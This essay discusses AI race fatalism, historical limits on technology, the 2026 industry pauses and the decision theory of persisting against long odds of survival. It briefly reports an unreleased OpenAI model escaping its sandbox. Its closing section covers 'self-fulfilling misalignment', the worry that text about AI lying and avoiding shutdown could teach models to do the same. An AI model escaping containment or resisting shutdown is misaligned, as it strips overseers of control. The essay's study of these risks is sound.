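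Oldenburg and Papyshev also find fatalism among critics of the industry. They argue that some scholars who study AI's present harms treat those harms as so deeply rooted that reform looks futile. Oldenburg and Papyshev count people who fear extinction among those who present the technology's path as predetermined. That is only partly fair, because the MIRI text they use to represent this group calls for governments to halt AI development or regulate it strictly.

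### Technologies that people held back

Grace's 2022 essay is the best-known reply to race fatalism from inside the AI safety field. She wrote it because people who had spent fifteen years trying to design a perfectly safe superintelligence kept telling her that slowing AI was hopeless. She thought they were willing to attempt almost impossible science but not difficult politics. She had no firm view on whether slowing AI would be good, but thought people should not dismiss it without much more thought.

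Grace argued that restraint is ordinary. Her examples of valuable technologies that people have slowed, out of concern for safety or ethics, include these:

- The US Food and Drug Administration banned human trials of vaccines against strep A from the 1970s to the 2000s, although the disease killed about 500,000 people a year worldwide.
- Early researchers on recombinant DNA, which combines genes from different organisms, organised a moratorium and then guidelines that prohibited certain experiments.
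- Scientists in most countries have barely pursued human cloning or the genetic modification of babies. A scientist in China who edited the genes of babies went to prison.
- Concern about safety has slowed nuclear power, fracking and genetically modified food.

She added that economic forces are often weaker than people think. Even a very profitable invention can wait for years because nobody tries to develop it. Alexander Fleming noticed in 1928 that a mould affected bacteria, but nobody made a serious effort to turn it into a drug until 1939, although bacterial illnesses killed about 300,000 Americans in 1930 alone.

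Human genetics is the most impressive example of restraint, because countries held back without explicitly agreeing to, even though a country that went ahead might have become more competitive. The strep A vaccine ban is less relevant because, although it led to many deaths, no country feared that a rival with the vaccine would dominate it.

Restraint has a worse record where military power is at stake. The Soviet Union signed the treaty banning biological weapons in 1972 and then secretly ran a huge programme to make them. Nuclear non-proliferation, which Grace cites as a success, has kept the number of nuclear states small, but it did not stop the first two from building tens of thousands of warheads. She also mentions that the physicist Leo Szilárd and his colleagues withheld research in the 1940s to avoid helping Germany. That slowed Germany, but the United States built the bomb as fast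 as it could.

The reply that AI is different from cloning has some force, because advanced AI could bring both money and military power to whoever moves first. Karpf (2026), in *Who Should Pace the Frontier?*, notes that Anthropic boasts of a possible market worth $30 trillion. Cloning never offered anything like that. But Karpf, who studies the public writing of technology executives, concludes that nothing about AI's future is inevitable. He thinks technology develops where there is money to be made, and that regulation changes where that is. The history of nuclear power supports his view, since it was valuable to both companies and governments and regulation still slowed it in many countries.

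Grace's cases refute the claim that nobody ever slows a valuable technology. They are much weaker evidence that rival powers could agree never to build a decisive one. A delay of a few years may be worthwhile even if a permanent ban is unachievable.

Another objection, which Grace attributes to the blogger Scott Alexander, is that a campaign against AI would mostly slow the United States, and within it the companies that listen. More reckless developers would then build superintelligence first. People who make this objection accept that AI can be slowed down and doubt only that a campaign would slow the right developers. The objection is strong against asking one company to stop alone, but weak against rules that bind every company in a country. Whether it is strong against a whole country slowing down depends on how far behind that country's foreign rivals are.

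### What happened in 2026

Events in 2026 tested parts of this argument. *OpenAI Is Slowing Down Its AI Training* (Heath, 2026) reported that OpenAI paused some of its training in August, after an unreleased model escaped its sandbox, the closed environment meant to contain it. According to OpenAI's own account, *Path to Astra* (September 2026), one kind of training stopped for two weeks, and the company's largest planned run resumed on 28 August.

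In September, Sam Altman, OpenAI's chief executive, told employees he was considering a voluntary pause with rival laboratories. Siddiqui (2026) wrote in *OpenAI seizes on rogue AI fears, pinkie promises it's being responsible* that getting competitors to agree might be difficult.

Amodei published his first essay a few days later, linking his proposal to an open letter called *Pacing the Frontier*. He argued that a pause would have made little sense in 2023, because the models of the time were too weak to teach researchers much about dangerous ones. Now, he wrote, an extra year or two could greatly reduce the risk. He proposed three steps:

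1. Each leading company lets independent evaluators work inside it, with access like an employee's.
2. Companies in democratic countries agree on safety standards and on limits to the rate of unchecked progress, with help from governments.
3. Democratic governments try to coordinate with authoritarian ones, as far as they can verify compliance.

Anthropic committed itself to the first step at once. Altman agreed that the industry needed to slow down and promised to admit evaluators too. Elon Musk endorsed the proposal but said that research was unlikely to slow and that companies could instead withhold new abilities from the public, according to Outlook India's *Anthropic CEO Calls For AI Industry To Slow Down, Proposes Three-Step Plan*. Musk's version would protect people from a bad product but not from a system that escapes before release, as OpenAI's model did.

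Governments responded less warmly. Trump rejected a slowdown, and the Global Times, a Chinese state newspaper, described Amodei's call as an attempt to preserve an American monopoly and shut China out of AI governance. The commentator Alberto reported both reactions in *The AI Industry Has Finally Discovered the Hardest Test* and concluded, "So I guess it ain't happening."

China's suspicion was understandable. According to The Indian Express' *Anthropic co-founder’s 3 steps to pace AI development*, Amodei wanted to coordinate with China on safety while continuing to restrict its access to advanced chips, and he insisted that a slowdown must not let Beijing overtake the United States and its allies. A government asked to coordinate on those terms may reasonably doubt that the request is about safety.

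Yet both governments took small steps within weeks. On 29 September Trump and the heads of six technology companies signed the White House Accord on Super Intelligence, which covers internal controls, an outside auditor and a committee of each company's board. The accord is voluntary, according to the Associated Press report *Trump says top tech firms have signed accord to 'self-police' AI development* (September 2026). After Trump hosted the Chinese president, Xi Jinping, that month, the White House also announced a dialogue with China on superintelligence and a hotline for reporting AI incidents. None of these steps requires anyone to slow down. A hotline may still help later, because governments will need ways to talk to each other if they want to verify a future agreement.

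On 30 November, Amodei announced that Anthropic had delayed the first stage of training its next model by at least six weeks, from November to January. The company also paused general releases of new frontier models, according to The Straits Times' *Anthropic CEO Amodei outlines plan to put ‘speed limit’ on AI* (2026). When a newly trained model advances the frontier, Anthropic must now wait 14 days before using it to help build its successors, except in safety work. Amodei said that no particular incident had caused the training delay, and that it could last longer. Diario TI's *Amodei pide leyes para frenar la IA de frontera* noted that he presented these measures as experiments rather than permanent commitments.

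Amodei wrote that leading American laboratories are rarely more than a few months apart. A six-week delay uses up almost half of a three-month lead. If competition made any such sacrifice impossible, as the strongest form of race fatalism holds, Anthropic would not have announced the delay.

The evidence is limited because the two companies that slowed were among the leaders, which could do so more easily than a laboratory struggling to catch up. Their pauses were also partial and lasted weeks or months, so they are weak evidence on whether a ten-year halt is possible. Rivals did not obviously follow. According to Freedom Bunker's *Skynet With A Press Office* (2026), a hostile account of Amodei's plan, Google released four Gemini 4 models between mid-October and 18 November. Google had presumably trained most of them earlier, so the releases don't show that it sped up because Anthropic slowed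 down. But this is the kind of news that makes a director think her own p is too high.

The voluntary promises have also proved hard to keep in full. The commentator Zvi Mowshowitz argued in *On Dario’s Second Pacing the Frontier Essay* that the laboratories have admitted evaluators but have not given them all the access an employee would have, partly to protect company secrets. Partial access would limit how much evaluators can reassure a company's rivals.

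### Law or agreement

The essays of 30 November suggest that the two companies' leaders see the problem differently. Amodei wants Congress to require a waiting period of 60 to 90 days before a much more capable model can help build the next one, and to let regulators block dangerous training. He argues that self-regulation is not enough because one company that ignored the rules could endanger everyone. In their essay, Altman and OpenAI's president, Greg Brockman, propose that laboratories agree to limit how far superintelligence may exceed human intelligence. Diario TI's *OpenAI propone limitar cuánto puede superar la IA a las personas* points out that Altman and Brockman do not say who would check compliance or what would happen to a company that broke the agreement.

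In the first game above, OpenAI's approach could work, because laboratories that trusted one another would have no reason to cheat. In the second it would fail, and only something like Amodei's law would help. Anthropic's own conduct fits the need for a law. It imposed a 14-day wait on itself, less than a quarter of the shortest wait it wants Congress to impose on everybody, as one would expect from a company that thinks pausing alone would hurt it more than pausing with its competitors.

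Another possible explanation is that large companies like rules that burden smaller competitors, as Ng argued about warnings of doom. Brivael Le Pogam, who co-founded an AI video company, made this objection to Amodei's plan and added that Amodei offered no safeguard against a regulator who abused the power to shut a company down. Amodei would apply the rules only to the leading developers, which protects small companies but not one about to join the leaders.

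### Would they stop if they could?

Amodei's phrase "both infeasible and undesirable" contains two claims. The first is race fatalism, while the second would remain even if every rival agreed to stop. In both games above, the laboratories prefer a joint pause to a joint race, so they should welcome a pause that binds everyone. Someone who would refuse such a pause must prefer the joint race, perhaps because AI could cure diseases sooner. If many leaders think so, the race does not depend on what they believe about each other, and persuading them that restraint is possible would not end it.

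Mowshowitz wants Amodei to say whether an indefinite pause would be desirable if all the relevant parties joined, a question Mowshowitz credits to Scott Alexander. Amodei's worry about authoritarian states applies only if those states keep building AI. His other reasons for continuing are AI's benefits and his belief that people can build it safely, and he promises that Anthropic would stop if it no longer believed this. OpenAI's leaders have come closer to an answer. They wrote that they would rather never build superintelligence than build it in a way that gave up human control, which suggests that they would accept a joint pause at least in that case.

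Anthropic's founding is the clearest case in which a belief about rivals may have strengthened the race. Its leaders thought others would build powerful AI anyway, and that a careful company at the front could pull them towards better practice. For example, Amodei says that when recruits choose Anthropic because of a responsible practice, he asks them to tell the companies they turned down, which then become much more interested in it. He also concedes that being ahead accelerates the field. Mowshowitz argues that Anthropic's pursuit of superintelligence induces others to pursue it too, and that this is a bad bargain if the safety practices they copy are inadequate. Nobody has measured either effect, so outsiders cannot tell whether Anthropic has done more to make the race safer than to speed it up.

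Even without fatalism, profit would also keep some companies racing. A company can sincerely cite its rivals as a reason to race and still have a lot of money at stake, as Karpf says of Anthropic, which was preparing to go public when Amodei first called for a slower pace. But by Biggs's test for a self-fulfilling prophecy, the pauses of 2026 suggest that different beliefs would have made some difference, because the companies held back when their leaders became more worried and hoped that others would join them.

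Senator Bernie Sanders and Representative Greg Casar have proposed a bill that would permanently ban superintelligent AI, and Casar dismissed Amodei's plan to slow development as insufficient, according to Common Dreams' *As Anthropic CEO Calls for AI Slowdown* (2026). An American ban would not bind China, so the bill's supporters also need an international agreement. A legislator who is sure that China would never accept one will vote against the bill for fear of losing the race, and Chinese officials who expect that vote will have less reason to offer an agreement.

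## If survival is very unlikely, is it still rational to try?

A legislator who votes against a treaty because she thinks it hopeless may have misjudged the odds. But even if she is right that humanity is very unlikely to survive, it doesn't follow that she should stop trying. Low odds make most efforts less useful, which is a serious reason to consider doing something else. Whether that reason is good enough depends on what is at stake, what else she could do with her time, and how much she can trust her estimate.

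### Why the same work achieves less at long odds

A student who expects about 50 marks on tomorrow's exam, where the pass mark is 50, should study tonight, because a few extra marks could decide the result. A student who expects 10 will almost certainly fail whatever she does tonight, and one who expects 90 will almost certainly pass. A graph of the chance of passing against hours of study would be nearly flat at first, climb steeply in the middle and flatten out again near the top. Some people in AI safety use the logistic curve, the best-known curve of this shape, to think about humanity's chances of survival.

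The arithmetic is easiest with odds. If p is the chance of success, the odds are p / (1 − p), the chance of success divided by the chance of failure. A 50% chance means odds of 1, and a 1% chance means odds of 1/99. On a logistic curve, a given amount of work multiplies the odds by the same number wherever you start. Here is what happens when the work doubles them:

| Chance before | Chance after | Gain in percentage points |
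|---|---|---|
| 0.1% | 0.2% | 0.1 |
| 1% | 2% | 1 |
| 10% | 18% | 8 |
| 50% | 67% | 17 |
| 90% | 95% | 5 |
| 99% | 99.5% | 0.5 |

Work that doubles the odds of survival adds about 17 percentage points to a 50% chance but only about one point to a 1% chance. The gap is wider for small contributions, because the gain is proportional to p(1 − p), where p is the current chance of survival. This is 0.25 at 50% and about 0.01 at 1%, so the same small effort adds about 25 times as much at 50% as at 1%.

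In MIRI's *Security Mindset and the Logistic Success Curve* (2017), a conversation between two invented characters, Yudkowsky used this reasoning to argue for abandoning some projects. Amber has invested in a company that builds drones to buy and sell goods in poor countries, and its boss doesn't take security seriously. She begs Coral, a security expert, to help anyway, since raising the chance of a secure product from 0% to 10% would be worth a great deal. Coral replies that advice doesn't add percentage points. If the odds against success are 1,000,000 to 1, good advice might improve them to 200,000 to 1, which still rounds to a 0.0% chance. She thinks people sometimes have to give up on what they cannot save, but that it can make sense to work hard on a project with a 15% chance.

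The serious case for giving up applies Coral's reasoning to humanity. On this view, effort does change the outcome, but only slightly, and the same effort might achieve more elsewhere. This makes it much better than the idle argument, which holds that effort makes no difference.

But the curve is an assumption. Coral says it holds "often", and nobody has measured how humanity's chances respond to effort. The curve also gives a reason to persist. Seven separate doublings of the odds would turn a 1% chance into 56%. The first adds one point and the last adds 17, but the last adds that much only because of the other six. The average gain is about eight points. Long odds are therefore a stronger reason to stop for someone working alone than for someone who expects many others to join in.

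### Dignity points

Odds can be measured in bits by taking their logarithm to base 2, so that doubling the odds always adds one bit. An even chance is 0 bits, a 1% chance is about −6.6 and a 99% chance is about +6.6. In his 2022 post, Yudkowsky measured "dignity" in these bits, so doubling humanity's odds of survival adds the same amount of dignity at 1% as at 50%.

His reason for counting this way was mainly psychological. He had worked hardest when survival looked about as likely as not, on the steep part of the curve, where effort achieves the most. He expected people near the bottom of the curve to get discouraged and wanted to give them a goal they could reach.

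*MIRI's "Death with Dignity" in 60 seconds*, a LessWrong summary of the idea, describes three options for a person who cares about survival but sees no decent chance of it. She could change her psychology so that long odds stop discouraging her, but people rarely manage this. She could persuade herself that some plan will probably work. Or she could change her goal from survival to improving the odds of survival. According to the summary, Yudkowsky prefers changing the goal because someone who forces herself to believe in a plan will draw conclusions from that false belief and become wrong about other things too.

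Changing the goal can also lead to different decisions. If you know exactly what each plan would do, the one that raises the log odds most also raises the chance of survival most. This is not always true of gambles. Suppose humanity has a 1% chance and you must choose between two plans:

- The cautious plan is certain to double the odds, which gives a chance of about 2%.
- The bold plan has a 10% chance of raising survival to 30% and a 90% chance of lowering it to 0.5%.

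The bold plan gives an average survival chance of 0.1 × 30% + 0.9 × 0.5% = 3.45%, so anyone who simply wants humanity to survive should choose it. But on average it lowers the log odds of survival by about 0.4 bits, while the cautious plan raises them by 1 bit. A person who took dignity points literally would therefore choose the cautious plan, despite its lower chance of survival.

This bias towards caution may be useful, because people tend to overrate their own bold plans. If the bold plan had only a 3% chance of working, the average chance of survival would be about 1.4%, and the cautious plan would be better on both measures.

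### "Play to your outs"

Many readers disliked the post's talk of dying, and Jeffrey Ladish, who works on AI safety, offered an alternative in *Don't die with dignity; instead play to your outs* (2022). The phrase comes from the card game Magic: The Gathering, where an "out" is a card that would let a losing player win. A player who is far behind can try to lose slowly, or she can work out which cards would still save her and plan around drawing one. Suppose careful defence would win one game in a hundred, while an attack needs a card that comes up one time in five and then another piece of luck that comes one time in four. The attack would win five games in a hundred, so she should attack even though she will probably lose.

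Ladish thought he and Yudkowsky had the same strategy and differed only in attitude. "Dying with dignity" made him think of a terminally ill patient who has accepted death, while he pictured the card player as careful and engaged. He said a leading alignment researcher had told him they were less motivated because Yudkowsky constantly said that every plan would fail. This is one person's report, and Ladish admitted he didn't know how large the effect was.

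Ladish knew of no winning card, so he said playing to your outs might mostly mean looking for them. People could search for alignment methods that might work, recruit exceptionally talented researchers, or find policies that would gain time and make the race less intense.

Readers pointed out that the analogy fails in two ways. A card player knows what is in her deck, but nobody knows every way in which humanity could survive, so someone who thinks she has found the last hope may take a drastic step that ruins several others she hasn't thought of. If a hundred people each pursue a different way to survive, they may also interfere with one another.

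A card game also has only one thing at stake. In life, a drastic measure might justify great sacrifices if it improves humanity's chance by two percentage points, but not if it adds only 0.02. Advice to play for the best remaining out, however poor it is, omits this comparison between the improvement and the sacrifices.

One commenter who defended dignity as a goal thought people can judge which of two plans is saner and more careful even when they can't tell which is likelier to prevent extinction. The commenter compared this to programming, where tidying up the code helps when you don't know where the errors are. Another said that going through a period of mourning had been important, but that it was the wrong mood for getting through a day's work.

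*A collection of approaches to confronting doom, and my thoughts on them* (2025) discusses a different complaint, by the forum writer TurnTrout. He imagined his mother locked in a vault and argued that looking for dignified plans is not the same as looking for plans that would get her out. The essayist wasn't convinced. After being faced with a wife's cancer, the essayist had tried many things to avoid later finding something untried that might have saved her. She recovered. The story shows that a person can be motivated by how their conduct will look and still do everything possible for someone else, though this may not be true of everyone.

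### Acting as if a hopeful assumption were true

Suppose Dora gives 80% to a gloomy theory of AI, on which humanity has a 0.1% chance of survival, and 20% to a hopeful one, on which it has a 40% chance. Her overall estimate is about 8%. If a small effort would shift the log odds equally on either theory, its value on each is proportional to her confidence in the theory times p(1 − p):

- Gloomy: 0.8 × 0.001 × 0.999 ≈ 0.0008
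- Hopeful: 0.2 × 0.4 × 0.6 = 0.048

About 98% of the value of her effort depends on the hopeful theory, although she gives it only a 20% chance of being true. So she should choose work that would help if it is true. She doesn't have to believe it, and she can still bet against it at even odds.

Eric Drexler, an engineer best known for his early writing on nanotechnology, makes a stronger claim in *AI Options, not ‘Optimism’*. He thinks that if superintelligence can't be steered, nothing else will matter. So in every future worth planning for, people will have powerful AI to help with other problems, such as software security and conflict between states. He distinguishes spectators, who estimate the odds, from participants, who assume success and work backwards to what it requires. He doesn't consider himself an optimist, because he isn't predicting success.

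Drexler's reasoning is sound for anything that survival requires. If people need to solve both A and B, solving A is worthless unless somebody also solves B, so a person working on A may as well assume that somebody will. Ladish likewise distinguished things that have to go right from assumptions that people merely find comfortable. But people can easily mistake one route to survival for the only route. They need steerable superintelligence only if someone builds superintelligence, and MIRI hopes that governments will stop anyone from building it. People whose plans take superintelligence for granted give up on that hope without examining it.

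In 2022, Yudkowsky warned against assuming that an unpleasant fact is false on the grounds that everyone will die anyway if it is true. In his experience, people who reason this way do it again each time they meet another unpleasant fact. If a plan needs five independent assumptions that are each 50% likely, all five will hold only about 3% of the time (0.5⁵). He thought such reasoning could be justified at most once, and that people who use it usually lose track of how many assumptions they have made.

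He also worried that "we're all dead anyway" would excuse reckless schemes. Dora's example shows what is wrong with this excuse. A reckless act does almost no harm if the gloomy theory is true, because humanity was almost certain to die anyway, but it could destroy a 40% chance of survival if the hopeful theory is true. Dora therefore has the same reason to be careful as she has to concentrate on the hopeful theory.

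An informal test suggests that people do slide from "this must be true or we lose" to "this is probably true". In *Optimistic Assumptions, Longterm Planning, and "Cope"* (2024), the LessWrong writer Raemon described asking three junior alignment researchers to solve levels of the puzzle game Baba Is You, writing a complete plan before making any moves. Each researcher found the level nearly impossible unless some doubtful assumption was true, gave that assumption about a 70% chance, and failed. Each did this three times with nearly the same confidence, and all nine assumptions were false. If the estimates had been accurate and independent, the chance of nine failures would have been less than one in 30,000.

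A later group, which included more experienced and more pessimistic people, seemed to do better. One person solved the level on the first attempt, and another failed but had given a suitably low estimate. Raemon did not present this as a controlled experiment, and he noted that the game's designers make its levels counterintuitive on purpose. But the players knew that each level had a solution, so they could assume that something unexpected must work, and they still guessed wrong about what it was. Alignment researchers don't know whether their problem can be solved in time.

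Dora's 98% is therefore only as reliable as her 20%. If she had talked herself into the 20% and an honest estimate was 0.2%, only about a third of the value of her effort would depend on the hopeful theory. She can guard against this by writing down everything her plan assumes, giving each assumption a probability before she needs it to be true, and multiplying the probabilities.

### From "it achieves little" to "stop"

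Even a small improvement can be worth a lot if enough is at stake. Suppose a person's career would raise humanity's chance of survival by one in a million if that chance were 50%. With eight billion people alive, that would save 8,000 lives on average. At a 1% chance of survival, the same career would be 25 times less useful, but it would still save about 320. Few other careers save so many, and this counts only people alive today. *EU Maximizing in a Gloomy World*, a short forum post, credits the AI safety researcher Ryan Greenblatt with the general point that trying to save humanity can have enormous expected value even if humanity is probably doomed. The post compares worrying about doom you can't change to worrying about money you have already spent.

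This argument becomes less reliable as the probabilities get smaller. Nobody can measure whether a career raises the chance of survival by one in a million, and research or campaigning can also do harm. If someone can't tell whether her work raises or lowers the chance by that much, multiplying by eight billion people only makes the error bigger. The argument is much stronger for work that would be useful under many assumptions, such as training researchers, than for a plan that can succeed in only one way.

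Whether to stop also depends on the alternative. If someone could do more good by working on preventing pandemics, she should consider it, whatever the odds of surviving AI. But an AI catastrophe would reduce the value of the alternatives too. Saving a five-year-old from malaria normally gives the child perhaps 60 more years. If AI kills everyone in ten years, it gives the child only ten. So a person who becomes more pessimistic should lower her estimate of the value of most long-term projects, not just AI safety. Pessimism mainly favours things that bring benefits soon, such as relieving suffering now and enjoying time with one's family.

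The estimate may be wrong. Dora thinks the gloomy theory is the most likely, but if she considered only that theory, she would put the chance of survival at 0.1% and undervalue her effort by a factor of nearly 50. For her overall estimate to be that low, she would have to give the hopeful theory less than a 1 in 400 chance of being true. People who have thought about alignment for years, such as Yudkowsky and Christiano, still disagree about it, so that much confidence is hard to justify.

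*A Slow Guide to Confronting Doom* (2025) describes the temptation to conclude that doom is inevitable. Certainty can feel easier than living with uncertainty, and bad news hurts less if you have no hope left to lose. The essayist thinks a catastrophe is very likely but can't rule out a 3% or 5% chance that things go well, and concludes that a good person in this position doesn't give up and retire to the countryside.

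The essayist doesn't think everyone should always work as hard as possible, though. Someone in the steep middle of the curve should play less and work more, and someone at the bottom should give up less of the present. The essayist credits another forum member with the idea of a trade between your selves in different possible worlds. You agree to work very hard if your efforts turn out to matter, and in return you get more time for hobbies if they don't. Yudkowsky was doing something similar when he let himself try a little less hard. So long odds usually justify one of the many options between exhausting yourself and stopping.

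### Can hope be rational when the evidence is bad?

Philosophers have studied a more ordinary version of this problem: how a person can reasonably pursue a difficult goal when the evidence suggests she will fail. In *Grit*, Morton and Paul (2019) argue that willpower explains only part of persistence, and that people often quit because setbacks make them less confident of success. A student whose articles keep getting rejected may stop writing because she has concluded that she isn't good enough, even if she has the willpower to write another.

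Morton and Paul argue that people with grit stay confident partly because they demand stronger evidence than an impartial observer would before lowering their expectations. They think this can be rational, since evidence often allows more than one reasonable interpretation, and a person who abandoned every difficult project at the first bad sign would rarely achieve anything. But they also think that many persistent people are deluded and should quit. Most successful novelists collected many rejections first, but far more people collect the same rejections and never succeed. Persistence must also compare well with the person's alternatives, and Morton and Paul suggest that people living in poverty may do better if they respond to bad news quickly.

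Their account mostly helps people who are still fairly confident. It could justify a researcher in keeping her estimate of survival at 30% when an observer would lower it to 20%. It is less useful to someone who already believes the chance is 1% and wants to know whether to continue.

In *Hope as a Source of Grit*, the philosopher Rioux (2021) imagines two novelists, Gabriel and Jules, whose first books were rejected by the same six publishers. They want success equally and agree that it is unlikely. Jules looks for other work, while Gabriel keeps revising and sending out his manuscript. Rioux thinks both can be rational. Part of Gabriel's hope is that he attends more to how good success would be than to how unlikely it is, and this makes him more willing to take a risk.

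Standard decision theory doesn't allow for this difference. It multiplies the value of each outcome by its probability, so people with the same beliefs and desires should prefer the same options. Rioux uses a more permissive theory by Lara Buchak, which lets people give good but unlikely outcomes more or less weight than their probability. For example, suppose success is worth 100, failure is worth 0, and giving up is worth 5. With a 1% chance of success, trying is worth 1 under the standard theory, so both novelists should give up. But if Gabriel weights a chance by its square root, 1% counts as 10%, so trying is worth 10 to him and he should continue.

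Many decision theorists reject theories of this kind, and a person could use one to defend almost any long shot by choosing a generous enough weighting. Still, Rioux's account has an advantage for pessimists about AI, because it doesn't require them to exaggerate their chances. Gabriel believes his chances are 1% and acts on the hope anyway, which is close to what Ladish wanted and consistent with Yudkowsky's rule against pretending.

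Rioux also discusses Cheshire Calhoun's view that hope gives people no new reasons to act. Calhoun thinks low odds discourage people by making their present work look wasted. Hope changes their background sense of the future from one of failure to one of success, so they can do what they already had good reason to do. Dignity points have the same purpose, but they make each contribution count even if the effort fails, which may be why some readers found them bracing and others unbearable.

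Philosophical defences of hope and grit usually concern people who mainly risk their own time. Gabriel may waste ten years on a bad novel, but his failure endangers nobody else. An alignment researcher or treaty campaigner who persists for too long also mainly risks their own time. But the director of an AI laboratory puts everyone at risk if she demands unusually strong evidence before doubting her safety plan, or attends more to the benefits of success than to the chance of failure. Hope makes it reasonable to keep looking for a way to survive, but it would be reckless to act on the same hope by building a superintelligence before anyone has found one.

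## Have warnings of doom helped to bring the danger closer?

In *The Adolescence of Technology* (January 2026), Amodei advises readers to avoid "doomerism" and, in a parenthesis, calls the belief that doom is inevitable "both a false and self-fulfilling belief". He later explains why he thinks it is false. In his view, pessimists mistake a vague argument about incentives for a proof, and people who don't build AI every day underestimate how often tidy theories about it turn out to be wrong.

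His only support for the word "self-fulfilling" is an account of recent politics. In 2023 and 2024, he writes, some of the least sensible people became the most prominent, often through sensational social media accounts. They used language that sounded like religion or science fiction and demanded extreme measures without the evidence to justify them. By his account, this led to a backlash and the subject became culturally polarised. By 2025 the opportunities of AI were driving many political decisions, even as the real danger came closer.

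If this story is true, some warnings were counterproductive. But people who demand drastic laws are not fatalists, since they think the laws would work. To show that believing doom is inevitable helps bring it about, Amodei would need examples of people who gave up and so made disaster more likely, and he names none. His essay also contains a rival explanation for the political deadlock. He writes that there is so much money in AI, "literally trillions of dollars per year", that even the simplest restraints struggle to pass.

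In *On The Adolescence of Technology*, Zvi Mowshowitz objects to Amodei's use of "doomerism" as a slur. He blames the backlash against AI warnings mainly on a coordinated effort by powerful economic interests, and also on the passage of time, since people took the lack of deaths so far as evidence that the warnings were overblown. He concedes that his own side made mistakes, including the 2023 letter calling for a pause and some draft laws that would have covered too many models. Still, he thinks most of the worried people were extraordinarily restrained, and that too much restraint would have kept them from being heard.

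Neither man offers data, and each blames people he already disagreed with. But warnings could also have done harm more directly, by drawing talented people, investors and governments into building AI and by teaching AI systems how a hostile machine behaves.

### Worried people and the laboratories

Explaining why a superintelligence would be dangerous requires explaining how powerful it would be, and some people who hear the warning will want to own one.

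The philosopher and historian Émile Torres, in Salon's *AI doomers have warned of the tech-pocalypse* (2024), argued that no group has done more to speed up the race than the people who warn about it. Torres's main evidence is the history of the leading companies:

- DeepMind: In 2006 Yudkowsky co-founded the Singularity Summit, an annual conference, with the investor Peter Thiel and the engineer Ray Kurzweil. Demis Hassabis and Shane Legg spoke there in 2010, shortly before they co-founded DeepMind. Hassabis went to Thiel's house after the event to ask for money, and Thiel gave him $1.85 million. Jaan Tallinn, a co-founder of Skype who regards AI as by far the biggest risk of this century, invested the following year.
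- OpenAI: In 2015, the year he co-founded the company with Musk and others, Altman said AI would "most likely sort of lead to the end of the world".
- Anthropic: Amodei and six other former OpenAI employees founded it in 2021. Tallinn, whom Yudkowsky's writing had persuaded that AI could be an existential danger, led a $124 million funding round.

Musk also signed the 2023 letter calling for a pause and announced his own AI company, xAI, four months later.

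Altman made a similar claim on Twitter in 2023. He wrote that Yudkowsky had got many people in the industry interested in AGI, had helped DeepMind raise money when few respectable people took the subject seriously, and had been critical in the decision to start OpenAI. He joked that Yudkowsky might deserve the Nobel Peace Prize. Torres thinks Altman was partly teasing a critic but was not wrong. Altman co-founded OpenAI, so his account is fairly good evidence about that company but weaker evidence about DeepMind.

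Torres's history leaves it unclear whether worry or excitement helped to bring the danger closer. In 2001 Yudkowsky started a mailing list, to which Legg contributed, and its topics included "strategies to accelerate the Singularity". Yudkowsky still wanted superintelligence as soon as possible then, so some of the influence Torres attributes to doomers came from him while he was an enthusiast.

The dates also rule out fatalism about doom as the cause. Yudkowsky's despair became public in late 2021, when all three companies already existed. Before that, he and his colleagues were telling people that the outcome depended on how carefully somebody built the technology. That message gives a worried engineer a reason to start a careful company, which a belief in certain disaster would not. If any belief in inevitability contributed, it was race fatalism. Torres also makes this point, explaining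 that many of these people expected somebody to build AGI eventually and decided it might as well be them.

### Would the race have happened anyway?

Companies had ordinary commercial reasons to want software that could recognise faces, translate documents and write computer programs, so it is hard to believe Torres's conclusion that without the doomers there would probably be no race to build AGI today. Facebook opened an AI laboratory in 2013 under Yann LeCun, who thinks the catastrophic risks are overstated. Google researchers published the transformer, the design behind today's language models, in 2017 while trying to improve machine translation.

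The claim that the race would have started later is more plausible. Money for AGI was scarce in 2010, and Torres retreats to this weaker claim at one point, writing that DeepMind might not have started without the summit, or not when it did. Amodei writes that he and his co-founders were among the first to document the scaling laws, the finding that AI systems improve predictably as developers add computing power and training. People who feared the technology therefore helped to establish a finding that gave investors a reason to spend billions.

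Amodei thinks that if one company doesn't build powerful AI, others will do so "nearly as fast". If he is right, worried founders can have changed the date of its arrival only a little. But he has an interest in this answer, because it excuses his company.

Bringing the danger closer can mean making it come sooner or making it more likely, and the warnings may have done one without the other. Suppose they moved superintelligence from 2045 to 2035, but also cut the chance that its builders lose control from 50% to 30%, because more of them had thought about the problem. Someone who mainly wanted humanity to survive would be glad of the warnings, while someone who expected to die in the 2040s might not be. Nobody knows the real figures, and the warnings could also have made losing control more likely by leaving alignment researchers less time.

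### The Pentagon

Gary Marcus, a cognitive scientist who has long doubted that language models will lead to AGI, makes a related charge in *How AGI-is-nigh doomers own-goaled humanity* (2026). He argues that people who announced that AGI was imminent gave the AI companies free publicity and encouraged the White House to think that language models were critical to the nation's survival.

Marcus's example is a quarrel between Anthropic and the US defence secretary, Pete Hegseth. Amodei resisted the use of his company's AI for mass surveillance and for autonomous drones with no human in control. Hegseth rejected those limits and signed a contract with OpenAI, on terms that Marcus calls weak and full of loopholes. Marcus quotes the writer Casey Mock, who thinks the doomers' claims made Hegseth want the technology more. Mock adds that the doomers spent years worrying about AI that disobeys, and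 apparently never considered what the people running the government would do with technology they had heard would decide the course of history.

Warnings of doom may plausibly have helped to bring the danger closer, but Marcus has no evidence about what influenced Hegseth and says only that hype was "perhaps in part" the reason. Military planners would want software that can analyse surveillance and fly drones even if nobody had mentioned extinction, and the companies advertise its power themselves. Marcus also accepts that the United States and China would both have language models whatever anyone said. He complains more about forecasts that AGI is near than about forecasts that it will be fatal.

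Amodei may be a better example than the fatalists. In his January essay he wrote that a competent official would probably describe the arrival of powerful AI as the most serious threat to national security in a century, possibly ever. A defence secretary who believed that could easily decide that his department had to control the technology.

### Text that teaches machines to misbehave

In pretraining, a language model processes an enormous amount of text and learns to predict what comes next. In later stages, called post-training, developers reward it for acting as a helpful assistant. Pretraining teaches the model how many kinds of characters behave, including AI systems. In novels, news reports and safety research, powerful AI systems often lie, avoid shutdown and turn on their makers. So when a user tells the model that it is an AI, it may behave like the AI systems in those texts.

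In *Self-fulfilling misalignment data might be poisoning our AI models* (2025), Alex Turner, a researcher at Google DeepMind, popularised the worry that training AI models on writing about misaligned AI could make them misaligned, which he called "self-fulfilling misalignment". He told Transformer, in *Why AI reading science fiction could be a problem*, that the misbehaviour researchers were finding matched suspiciously well with what safety writers had predicted. Those writers may have been right, researchers may find only what they look for, or the writing may have caused the behaviour. Turner called the idea "pretty hypothetical" but thought the mechanism was probably real. He asked the leading companies to test it and, if the tests confirmed it, to act quickly.

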